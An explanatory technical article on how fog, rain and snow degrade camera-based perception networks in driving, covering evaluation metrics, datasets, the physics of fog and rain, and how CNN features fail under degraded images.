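# How rain, fog and snow affect driving perception networks, and how to test for it

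## Camera perception for driving and how its errors are measured

Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use cameras to find the vehicles, people and road surface around them. A neural network called a perception network turns the camera images into objects, labelled regions or distances that the rest of the driving system uses. Engineers train the network on many hand-labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its output is close to the labels. Fog, rain and snow change the images, so a network trained mostly on clear-weather images may miss objects or report objects that are not there. Measuring these errors requires knowing what the network outputs, which mistakes count, and what the ordinary test images look like.

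Perception errors caused by weather matter now because cars that use these systems are on public roads, where they can encounter rain, fog and snow. In a car with driver assistance, a human is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but a driverless car has no driver to do this. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that even vehicles with lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser light and radio waves, still need cameras to recognise what kind of road user is in front of them. The US road-safety agency has investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in poor visibility.

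### From the image to the driving decision

The network receives a camera image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Engineers often shrink the image first to save computing time, which leaves few pixels showing a distant car. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, scaled driving images from 1280 to 640 pixels wide. At that size, about 70 per cent of the labelled vehicles in daytime city scenes were less than 32 pixels high.

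Most research in this area concerns two tasks. One is object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in an image. The detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as car or person, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most boxes in the raw list are worthless. When Becker and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.001, their small detector reached its limit of 300 boxes on 44 per cent of the images. Someone therefore has to choose a confidence threshold, and the system discards every box below it. A low threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections.

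Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. It suits things that do not fit in a box, like a kerb or a stretch of drivable road. It does not separate objects of the same class, so two overlapping cars come out as a single patch of "car".

The planner is the part of the system that decides where the car goes next. *EMPERROR* (2024), a study of how faulty perception affects planners, describes the usual modular arrangement. The planner receives three-dimensional boxes and a map of the road seen from above, and from these it computes a trajectory for the next few seconds. The camera image itself does not reach it, so a cyclist who is absent from the detector's list is absent from the plan as well. Errors arrive in three forms: boxes with no object behind them, objects with no box, and boxes with the wrong position, size or heading. (Some systems go straight from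 sensor data to a trajectory, with no list of boxes in between. The scores below then apply only to whatever perception output the engineers can extract.)

### Counting the errors

Counting a detector's errors requires a rule for when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and the most common threshold is 0.5. A box of the right size has an IoU of exactly 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because the overlap is two thirds of a box and the total area is four thirds. The threshold therefore allows a sideways error of 100 pixels for a car 300 pixels wide, but only 4 pixels for a distant car 12 pixels wide.

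A predicted box that passes is a true positive (TP). One that matches nothing is a false positive (FP), and a real object without a matching box is a false negative (FN). Three scores follow from the counts:

- precision = TP/(TP+FP), the share of reported objects that are real
- recall = TP/(TP+FN), the share of real objects that the detector found
- F1 = 2TP/(2TP+FP+FN), a single score that counts both missed and false detections

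Suppose a set of test images contains 100 vehicles. In clear weather a detector finds 80 of them and adds 10 false boxes. In fog it finds 50 and adds 5. (The numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

| | Found | Missed | False boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Fog | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The detector misses half the traffic in the fog, but its precision rises slightly, so precision alone would make it look better. F1 falls, but it doesn't show whether the cause is missed vehicles or false detections. Finding that out requires the counts of each.

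All three scores also depend on the confidence threshold, and the best threshold varies across images. The detector that Becker and colleagues studied reached its best F1 at a threshold of about 0.27 on ordinary photographs of people and about 0.05 on heavily pixelated copies. A fixed threshold can therefore make a detector look worse on degraded images than it would with a better threshold, though in a car, performance at the fixed threshold may be what matters.

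Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a confidence threshold. The evaluator sorts all the boxes from highest to lowest confidence and records precision and recall after each one. AP is the area under the resulting curve. For example, if there are four real vehicles and five boxes that are, in order, right, right, wrong, right and wrong, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4 at the three correct boxes. The detector misses the fourth vehicle, which contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Researchers usually average AP over the object classes and often call the result mAP.

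AP depends heavily on the IoU pass mark. Some benchmarks use 0.5, while others average AP over pass marks from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), Faster R-CNN, a common detector design, scores 80.5 on clean PASCAL VOC photographs with the 0.5 pass mark and 36.3 on clean COCO photographs with the averaged method. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the scoring methods differ and COCO's photographs are also harder. The paper's summary scores for damaged images, mPC (mean performance under corruption) and rPC (mPC divided by the clean score), are calculated from AP, so they depend on the same choice of pass mark.

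For three-dimensional boxes, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) matches a predicted object to a real one if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and averages the results over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. It uses distance rather than IoU because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one at all, giving an IoU of zero. Matching by IoU would penalise camera-only detectors most, because they tend to misjudge distance.

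Segmentation uses IoU directly, with pixels in place of boxes. If an image shows 400 pixels of "person", and the network labels 300 of them correctly and another 100 pixels wrongly as "person", the IoU for that class is 300/(300+100+100), or 0.6. The mean over all classes is mIoU. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that ignoring the image and always predicting the most frequent class at each pixel position gives an mIoU of roughly 10 per cent, which is a useful baseline for judging other scores. They also warn that one nearby truck can outweigh a dozen distant ones, because pixels are counted over the whole test set. To address this bias, they proposed a second version of the score that gives the pixels of small objects more weight.

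### Which errors matter to a planner

In the foggy example above, the network missed 30 more vehicles. F1 drops by the same amount whether those vehicles were parked two streets away or braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) set out to measure this difference in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. The planner takes a map and the objects detected over the past two seconds. For each 30-centimetre square around the car, it outputs the probability that the car will be there at a given moment in roughly the next four seconds.

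The "planning KL-divergence" scores a detector by running the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and comparing the two forecasts. At each future time step, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all squares, where P is the forecast from the true objects and Q the forecast from the detected ones. The score is the total over all future time steps, which is zero for a perfect detector.

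They then removed five vehicles at a time from real scenes. The penalty grew when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the standard nuScenes score, which combines AP with the accuracy of the matched boxes, hardly changed. False boxes raised the penalty most when they lay on the path the car was about to take. In the worst case they found, a leading lidar detector of the time placed a false object directly in front of the car, and the forecast switched from driving on to stopping. In the scene with the best score, the detector had reported several people who did not exist, but the car was waiting at a light, so they did not affect what it should do.

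Philion and colleagues picked 75 scenes in which their planner-based measure and the nuScenes score differed on which set of errors was more dangerous, and 79 per cent of 730 survey responses agreed with the planner-based measure. This is decent evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that some comments suggested respondents had not understood the task. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* raises a more basic objection.

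According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), the planner-based measure assumes that an error's harm is proportional to how much it changes the planned path. But a half-second delay in braking may do more harm than a large swerve into an empty lane. Most published work on weather still reports AP, mIoU or F1 because these don't require a planner, though equal drops in these scores can mean very different risks.

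### The standard datasets and their weather

Nearly all the scores in this field come from a few public datasets. We need to define "clear weather" before we can say how much of it they contain. *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes in bad conditions, defines normal conditions as daytime with good visibility, no rain or snowfall, and no snow on the ground.

KITTI, the oldest of the four main datasets, was recorded in a way that almost guarantees it meets that definition. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it in daytime in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011. Their paper, *Vision meets Robotics*, mentions night, fog and rain only as future plans. *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compares the weather in several driving datasets and classes all of KITTI as clear or cloudy.

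Cityscapes, the standard dataset for segmentation, covers 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn. It has 5,000 finely labelled images, each of which took more than an hour and a half to label and check, and models are scored on 19 classes. Cordts and colleagues deliberately left out conditions such as heavy rain and snow because they thought these needed specialised techniques and datasets.

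The other two datasets are more varied. nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Caesar and colleagues report that 19.4 per cent of its labelled frames have rain and 11.6 per cent were recorded at night, while Tu and colleagues give 21.9 per cent for rain. It has no snow. The nuScenes team chose the scenes by hand, partly for variety, so these percentages do not show how often drivers in either city encounter rain.

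*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) has the most recordings of the four. It contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, gathered from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States, with one frame per video labelled for objects, weather and time of day. According to counts by Becker and colleagues, 53 per cent of the 69,863 labelled training images are labelled clear, 20 per cent partly cloudy or overcast, 8 per cent snowy and 7 per cent rainy, and almost all the rest have no weather label. Fog accounts for 130 images, about one in 540.

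Most of the clear images in BDD100K were taken at night, and only 18 per cent of its training images are both clear and taken by day. Researchers often say that such datasets consist mainly of clear daytime scenes, which is imprecise for BDD100K. Fog is clearly scarce. The weather labels are also rough. They do not record intensity, so drizzle and downpour share one tag, and *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found several images tagged "rainy" that show clear or cloudy skies.

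### Distribution shift, and how weather differs from an attack

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it processes in use. It can have causes other than weather, such as time of day. Yu and colleagues trained a detector on 30,000 daytime images. It scored 30.6 AP on daytime images and 23.6 on images from night, dawn and dusk.

Unfamiliar images explain only part of the gap. The second detector was trained on images from night, dawn and dusk, yet it reached only 25.3 on them. Suitable training added 1.7 points, but most of the gap remained, presumably because dark images are harder. Fog can lower scores for the same two reasons. The images may be unfamiliar, or they may contain less information, and more training data can fix only the first problem. We can't tell from a drop in score alone how much each cause contributes.

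Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to fool a network, often so slightly that a person sees no change. The attacker uses knowledge of the network, or repeated trials on it, to find the few alterations that do the most harm. Michaelis and colleagues treat such images as an extreme case of distribution shift and distinguish them from visible distortions like blur or snow, which are milder and far more common.

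Unlike an adversarial attack, rain is not designed to fool a particular network, and it usually changes the image in ways a person can see. A single successful alteration is enough to show a weakness to attack, because an attacker will use it. A weather test must also establish how likely the damaging conditions are and how much worse the network performs as they thicken. When engineers search by computer for the worst fog or rain a network could meet, the search resembles an attack, but it remains a weather test if it is restricted to conditions that could occur on a road.

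## What fog, rain and snow do to a camera image

Engineers need to know how real weather changes the light reaching a camera so that they can keep weather tests within conditions that could occur on a road. Fog is the simplest case, because a single equation describes most of what it does to a daytime image. Rain and snow have several effects at once, some of them on the road surface or the lens rather than in the air.

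### The fog equation

Fog consists of water droplets about 1 to 10 micrometres in size (Garg and Nayar, *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*). A camera can't pick out a single droplet, so each pixel shows the combined effect of all the droplets along its line of sight. The droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, which makes the object fainter. They also scatter daylight towards the camera, which adds a veil called airlight. The veil looks white or grey because the droplets are larger than the wavelengths of visible light and scatter all colours about equally.

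Assume that fog removes light at a constant rate of β per metre, called the extinction coefficient. Light of brightness L then loses βL·ds in crossing a thin slice of thickness ds. The share that remains after a distance d is the transmission, t = exp(−βd).

For the airlight, let A be the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. A slice at distance s from the camera scatters Aβ·ds of daylight towards the camera, and the fog in between lets through exp(−βs) of it. Adding up the slices from 0 to d gives A(1 − exp(−βd)), which is A(1 − t). The brightness of the pixel, I, is the sum of the two parts:

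I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air. Researchers usually call this equation Koschmieder's law. Objects close to the camera look normal because t is near 1, but as t approaches zero with distance, objects take on the brightness of the fog.

Fog reduces the contrast between two surfaces at the same distance. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so the difference in their brightness is simply multiplied by t. For β = 0.02 per metre, t is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, at 50 metres and exp(−2), or 14 per cent, at 100 metres. As an invented example, suppose a dark car has a brightness of 20, the wall behind it 120, and the fog 210. In clear air the car and the wall differ by 100. At 50 metres in this fog their values are 140 and 177, a difference of 37, and at 100 metres they are 184 and 198, a difference of 14. The fog makes the car much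 brighter as well as harder to tell from the wall.

Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility, V, the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β, so β = 0.02 corresponds to a visibility of 150 metres. Fog by definition has a visibility below 1 kilometre, so its β is at least about 0.003 (*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, 2017).

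| β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 50 m | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1,000 m | 86% | 74% |
| 0.008 | 375 m | 67% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 22% | 5% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The 5 per cent limit is a convention based on human eyesight, for a black object seen against the sky. A grey car on a grey road starts with less contrast, so it fades from view sooner. There is also no reason to expect a network to stop detecting an object at the same point as a person.

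Verbal labels for fog are less reliable than these numbers. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) defines moderate fog as a visibility of 375 metres and dense fog as 37.5 metres. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses 165 metres for light fog, 100 metres for moderate and 50 metres for dense. A network that copes with "moderate fog" in the first study may therefore have been tested at almost four times the visibility used in the second.

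### Where the fog equation fails

*DehazeNeRF* (2023), which describes a method for removing haze from sets of photographs, derives the fog equation from the general theory of light transport. The derivation assumes that the droplets emit no light and absorb very little, that each ray scatters only once, and that both the fog and the light falling on it are the same everywhere. The assumptions about emission and absorption are safe for water droplets, but on a road, rays can scatter more than once, and the fog and its lighting can vary from place to place.

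Real fog often comes in banks, so β can change along the line of sight. Transmission then depends on the total amount of fog in the way, not on distance alone. If a bank with β = 0.06 starts 60 metres ahead of the car and ends at 90 metres, an object at 100 metres keeps 17 per cent of its contrast, the same as in uniform fog with β = 0.018. But a car at 40 metres keeps all of its contrast, while in the uniform fog it would keep about half. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) treats uniform and patchy fog as separate image effects for this reason. Halder and colleagues also use a patchy model, which they consider more realistic.

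In dense fog, much of the light scatters more than once. Some of a lamp's light leaves the direct path, then scatters back towards the camera and arrives from a slightly different direction, so the lamp appears to have a soft glow around it. The equation models dimming at each pixel separately and has no term for light that spreads to neighbouring pixels.

Using a single value of A for the whole image also assumes daytime, as *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* acknowledges. Even by day, fog looks brighter towards a low sun than away from it. At night the assumption fails completely, because lamps light some parts of the fog and leave others dark.

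The equation adds up amounts of light, and *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016), a survey of haze removal, also assumes that pixel values are proportional to the light the camera receives. Ordinary image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so applying the equation directly to their values is an approximation.

### Rain and snow from the road to the sensor

Rain has no single equation of this kind. *A review of the impact of rain on camera-based perception* (2023) groups rain's effects by where they occur on the light's path from the object, through the air, to the sensor. The same grouping works for snow.

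| Where | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| In the scene | Dark skies, wet surfaces, puddles that mirror lights | White ground, hidden lane markings and kerbs |
| In the air | Fading caused by distant drops, streaks from near drops, spray from wheels | Fading caused by distant flakes, spots or streaks from near flakes, snow thrown up by wheels |
| At the camera | Drops on the lens or windscreen, changed exposure | Flakes, meltwater or ice on the lens or windscreen, changed exposure |

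These effects don't rise and fall together. The road stays wet after the rain stops, and a truck can cover a windscreen with spray when it isn't raining. The rainfall rate therefore describes only part of what happens to the image.

### Distant raindrops and lost contrast

Raindrops range from about 0.1 to 10 millimetres, so a typical drop is hundreds of times larger than a fog droplet. Rain therefore obscures the view much less than fog containing the same amount of water. A drop with a radius of 1 millimetre holds as much water as a million droplets with a radius of 10 micrometres, but the droplets together block about a hundred times as much area.

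Most raindrops are too far from the camera to cover a whole pixel, and their combined effect resembles thin fog. Halder and colleagues calculate the fraction of light that gets through the rain as exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d), where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and d is the distance. Their paper gives no unit for d, but it is unlikely to be metres, because rain of 50 mm/h would then hide everything more than 70 centimetres away.

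Halder and colleagues took the formula from a paper by Yoann Weber and colleagues on drawing rain in computer graphics. A French doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Rendu multi-échelle de pluie et interaction avec l’environnement naturel en temps réel*, contains the derivation. It combines published measurements of visibility with a standard formula for how many drops of each size a given rainfall contains, which gives V = 9.3·R^−0.67 kilometres. Converting V to β gives 0.312·R^0.67 per kilometre, so d must be in kilometres.

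In rain of 50 mm/h, β is about 4.3 per kilometre, or 0.0043 per metre, and the 5 per cent rule gives a visibility of about 700 metres. At 200 mm/h, visibility drops to about 280 metres.

| Rainfall rate | β (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 0.0009 | 3,300 m | 91% |
| 25 mm/h | 0.0027 | 1,100 m | 76% |
| 50 mm/h | 0.0043 | 700 m | 65% |
| 100 mm/h | 0.0068 | 440 m | 51% |
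| 200 mm/h | 0.0109 | 280 m | 34% |

Halder and colleagues describe about 10 mm/h as moderate rain and more than 50 mm/h as heavy. They write that rates above 200 mm/h usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics. Weather stations often report hourly totals, so such bursts are easy to miss. Five minutes at 200 mm/h adds only 17 millimetres to the hour's total. Even during such a burst, attenuation alone is far weaker than in dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres.

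If anything, the formula overstates the fading. Weinman, Eloranta and Shipley (1974) measured how rain weakened a laser beam over Madison, Wisconsin, and found β = 0.16·R^0.74 per kilometre. This gives a visibility of about 1,000 metres at 50 mm/h and 370 metres at 200 mm/h. The relation also varies from one rainfall to another. Donaldson (2006) explains in *Earth Sciences and Ecology Question #3743* that rain with unusually many large drops reduces visibility less at the same rainfall rate.

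Ordinary cameras show the same pattern, though less precisely. Kanazawa and Uchida (2024), in *Degradation of Commercially Available Digital Camera Images*, set up three cheap cameras and a rain gauge beside a river in the Japanese mountains and took a picture every minute for 235 days. They estimated transmission at different distances in each daytime image. Transmission fell roughly exponentially with both rainfall and distance, as the formula predicts, and beyond about 100 metres the values of β were close to those from earlier laser and radar research.

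Kanazawa and Uchida's estimates of β were much too high at shorter distances, even in dry weather. They think this was mainly because their software treated pale surfaces as haze. They also had only 12 images per camera at the highest rainfall rate, 0.8 millimetres per minute (48 mm/h). The study supports the shape of the formula, but it doesn't give accurate values of β for the distances at which a car in town has to react.

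### Streaks from nearby drops

Halder and colleagues calculated how many raindrops appear large enough in an image to be seen individually. For a stationary camera like the one used for KITTI, only 1.24 per cent of drops cover a pixel or more at 50 mm/h, and 0.7 per cent at 5 mm/h. The share is higher in heavy rain because it contains more large drops. At 50 mm/h, 98.7 per cent of the drops they considered for drawing as streaks were within 4 metres of the camera. The few individually visible drops affect the picture more noticeably than the thin veil from all the others.

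The distance at which a drop shrinks below one pixel depends on the lens and the resolution. Kanazawa and Uchida's cameras had a 112-degree view spread over 1,280 pixels, so a drop 2 millimetres across was smaller than a pixel at 0.86 metres. A camera with a narrower view or more pixels resolves drops further away, so the same shower can look different in images from two cameras on the same car.

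A raindrop looks like a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. A drop 2 millimetres across falls at about 6.3 metres per second, according to the formula in the French thesis. It falls 13 millimetres during an exposure of 2 milliseconds, the value Halder and colleagues use for KITTI, and 19 centimetres during one of 30 milliseconds. *FluidRain* (2026), which presents a method for removing rain from video, states that streaks follow the drops' motion relative to the camera, so wind and the car's speed change their direction and length. At 100 km/h the car moves forward more than four times as fast as a 2-millimetre drop falls, and the streaks spread outwards from a point ahead of the car.

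Rain streaks are usually brighter than what lies behind them. Garg and Nayar showed that a raindrop acts as a wide-angle lens that gathers light from almost half of its surroundings, often including a large piece of sky. To test this, they filmed drops falling in front of a board with six stripes in different shades of grey, and the drops' brightness hardly depended on the stripe behind them. A drop therefore stands out against a dark tree or a black car and almost disappears against a white sky.

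How much a raindrop stands out also depends on the exposure time. If a drop with brightness E_r covers a pixel for a time τ during an exposure T, and the background has brightness E_b, the pixel's average brightness changes by (τ/T)·(E_r − E_b). The 2-millimetre drop falls its own width in about 0.3 milliseconds, which is 16 per cent of a 2-millisecond exposure but only 1 per cent of a 30-millisecond one. Rain streaks therefore become longer and fainter as the exposure time increases.

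In *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, Garg and Nayar argue that a photographer can choose the exposure time and depth of field so that rain almost disappears. A car's camera has less freedom because it needs short exposures to keep moving traffic sharp, and short exposures make rain more distinct.

### Wet lenses, wet roads and dark skies

According to *Rain Removal in Traffic Surveillance* (Bahnsen and Moeslund, 2018), a falling drop affects a given part of the image for about one video frame, while a drop on the lens can stay for seconds or minutes. A drop on the lens blurs and bends the view behind it and spreads the light from lamps. If the camera is behind the windscreen, the drops sit on the windscreen instead, until the wiper removes them. *A Review of Detection and Removal of Raindrops in Automotive Vision Systems* notes that these drops distort the images used for many driving tasks,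 including reading traffic signs and working out the car's position. Where a drop lands matters as much as the rainfall rate, because one drop can completely cover a distant pedestrian.

Wheels throw up water from the road as spray. Unlike rain, spray is concentrated behind and beside other vehicles, so it hides the road users a following car most needs to see. When there is spray, rainfall alone doesn't predict image contrast, because the spray's density depends on traffic speed and how much water is on the road.

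A film of water makes asphalt darker and more like a mirror, so the road reflects headlights, tail lights and buildings, and puddles can show an upside-down copy of a vehicle. The fog equation can't produce these changes because it describes what happens to light on its way to the camera, whereas a wet road changes the light that leaves the scene, the J in the equation. Halder and colleagues note that their rain model leaves out wet surfaces and splashes. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020) add clouds to the list in an extended version of the work, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, and warn that without these cues an image may lack the overall look of a rainy scene.

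Rain clouds also reduce daylight, but a rainy image is not necessarily dark. The camera's automatic exposure restores the average brightness by keeping the shutter open longer or amplifying the sensor signal. A longer exposure blurs moving objects and lengthens the rain streaks, while amplification makes the image grainier. A test that only darkens a clear image therefore reproduces a change that a working camera would largely correct, and it misses the side effects of that correction.

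### Falling snow and snow on the ground

Falling snow reduces visibility more than the same amount of water falling as rain. Comparing published models, Bahnsen and Moeslund estimate that β is about half an order of magnitude (roughly three times) higher for snow. Snowfall equivalent to 5 mm/h of water would then leave a visibility of around 1 kilometre, compared with 3.3 kilometres for rain. This estimate is rough because the same amount of water can make a layer of dry snow several times as deep as a layer of wet snow. Donaldson describes the relation between snowfall and visibility as even more variable than the one for rain.

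Snowflakes near the camera are white and mostly opaque, whereas raindrops are transparent. Snowflakes fall slowly, at around 1 metre per second, so in a short exposure they look like spots when the car is standing still. When the car is moving, its speed stretches them into streaks. *Spatio-Temporal Frequency Analysis for Removing Rain and Snow from Videos* points out that each drop or flake affects only a few pixels, but that large numbers of them flicker in a statistically predictable way. A network that processes single images cannot use this pattern because it only appears over time.

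Snow on the ground is a separate condition that can last for weeks in clear weather. t is then close to 1, but the road looks very different from one in a summer dataset. Snow covers lane markings, hides the edge between road and pavement, and changes the outline of parked cars. The bright ground can also cause automatic exposure to darken everything else, so a person in a dark coat becomes a near-black shape. Pale surfaces caused errors in Kanazawa and Uchida's haze estimates, and fresh snow creates the same ambiguity over much of the image because whiteness may come from the air or from the object itself.

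### Night and headlights

At night, much of the light a car's camera uses comes from the car's own headlights. In fog, that light travels to the object and back, so the share that survives is exp(−2βd) instead of exp(−βd). With β = 0.02 per metre, an object 50 metres away returns 14 per cent of the light it would return in clear air, compared with 37 per cent for a single crossing. Light from another car's tail lights crosses the fog only once, which is one reason they can remain visible when the rest of the car is not.

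The airlight changes too, and the veil is brightest in the foreground, because droplets just in front of the car receive the strongest light and are closest to the camera. *Fast Reactive Control for Illumination through Rain and Snow* describes how headlights can make it harder to see in rain and snow, because drops and flakes reflect the light back towards the driver. The project's prototype headlight, which tracks falling drops and lights only the space around them, worked on water drops produced in a laboratory.

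Individual drops also look different at night. According to *Light and Water Drops*, a drop with no light shining directly on it is hard to see, while one in a beam can be the brightest thing in view. By day, the sky lights all the drops similarly. *GTAV-NightRain* (2022) notes that at night their brightness depends on nearby lamps, many of which are moving. The same rain can be almost invisible on an unlit road, then appear as dense, bright streaks when an oncoming car arrives.

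## How a degraded image leads a network into error

Fog weakens the detail in an image, while falling rain and snow also add detail that isn't part of the scene. Either change can make a perception network miss an object or detect one that isn't there, and the disruption begins in the network's first layers. Researchers have attributed the errors to the network's reliance on surface texture, its sensitivity to particular scales of detail, and internal settings that fit only clear weather. Most of their experiments use image classification, in which a network gives one label to a whole photograph, so they provide only indirect evidence about driving.

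### A foggy image in the first layers

Most of this research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN's first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the results. Many filters detect edges. They have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so their output is large where brightness changes and near zero on a plain surface. Later layers combine these outputs to detect larger patterns, such as wheels and windows.

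Fog reduces an edge filter's output by the same proportion as it reduces contrast. In the earlier example of a dark car in front of a wall, an output of 100 in clear air falls to 37 at 50 metres and 14 at 100 metres.

The next step can make the loss worse. After each filter, a CNN usually adds a constant learned in training and replaces any negative result with zero. If the constant is −20 (an invented value), the three outputs become 80, 17 and 0. The edge at 100 metres is still in the image, but this filter sends the later layers no signal for it.

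Experiments suggest that much of the harm from a degraded image occurs in a detector's backbone, which turns the image into features, before the head turns those features into boxes. Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors on COCO photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including snow, frost and fog. Giving Faster R-CNN a larger backbone raised its average precision (AP) from 36.3 to 41.3 on clean images and from 18.2 to 23.4 on damaged ones. A more elaborate head raised AP almost as much on clean images, to 40.4, but only to 20.1 on damaged ones. They concluded that a better head can't extract more information once the backbone's features are too badly impaired.

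### Why small, distant objects go first

An object's contrast and its size in the image both shrink with distance. With β = 0.02 per metre, a car 100 metres away covers a quarter as many pixels as one 50 metres away and has little more than a third of the contrast. The smaller an object is in the image, the fewer weak edges the network can combine.

CNNs also reduce the resolution of their features from stage to stage. After three halvings, a car 300 pixels wide covers about 37 positions across, but one 12 pixels wide covers only one or two. If fog removes the smaller car's signal at those positions, the network has no other positions on the car to make up for the loss.

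Faster R-CNN kept 50 per cent of its clean AP on the damaged COCO photographs but only 33 per cent on damaged Cityscapes images, which Michaelis and colleagues note contain many small objects. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size. The same detector's AP on Cityscapes fell steadily as artificial fog thickened:

| β (per metre) | Visibility | AP | Share of clean AP |
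|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear | 36.4 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

Some of this loss comes from the network's unfamiliarity with degraded images rather than from missing information. When its training set also included images repainted in the styles of artworks, the detector kept 72 per cent of its clean AP in the thickest fog instead of 51 per cent.

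### Rain streaks and spatial frequency

A rain streak is a thin bright line, so many edge filters respond strongly to it and produce a false edge. Streaks also cut across the outlines of real objects. Fog instead weakens the filters' response to real edges, and heavy rain does the same for distant vehicles. In heavy rain, the later layers therefore receive these weakened edges together with false edges from drops a few metres away.

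Spatial frequency describes this difference more precisely. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations across the whole picture (low frequencies) to changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted clean images from damaged ones and measured the frequencies in what was left. Fog and reduced contrast mainly changed low frequencies, while random noise contained a much larger share of high frequencies.

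Fog weakens edges, even though the change it makes to an image is mostly low-frequency. By the fog equation, fog changes a pixel by (1 − t)(A − J), where J is the pixel's value without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. This change is a smooth veil plus a faint negative of the scene. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so the change does too.

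Yin and colleagues then placed filters in front of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, to remove either fine detail or broad gradations. They also trained a version on images with random noise. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs each version classified correctly. The results for damaged images are averages over five levels of severity.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean | Fog | Low contrast | Noise |
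|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76 | 57 | 44 | 45 |
| Fine detail removed | 71 | 40 | 35 | 49 |
| Broad gradations removed | 75 | 65 | 49 | 40 |
| Trained with noise | 74 | 47 | 36 | 70 |

The networks that depended more on low frequencies did better on noisy images and worse on foggy ones. Artificial snow affected accuracy more like noise than like fog. Training that helps a network in one kind of weather can therefore hurt it in another. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, training with noise raised accuracy in snow from 85 to 88 per cent but lowered it in fog from 90 to 72 per cent.

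Frequency doesn't fully explain fog's effect on a network. When the researchers trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as their fog, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent. If only frequency mattered, this training should have helped. One likely reason it didn't is that noise adds a pattern unrelated to the scene, whereas fog fades the scene itself. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network learns to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of a photograph's content is in the low ones.

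*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes fog and haze as harder to train for than noise. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a network sensitive to a broad range of frequencies performed well on images with artificial weather, while one sensitive mainly to low frequencies performed best on blurred images.

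### Texture and shape

Another explanation is that CNNs recognise objects by surface texture rather than shape, and rain and snow easily disturb texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96 per cent of people's and 22 per cent of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

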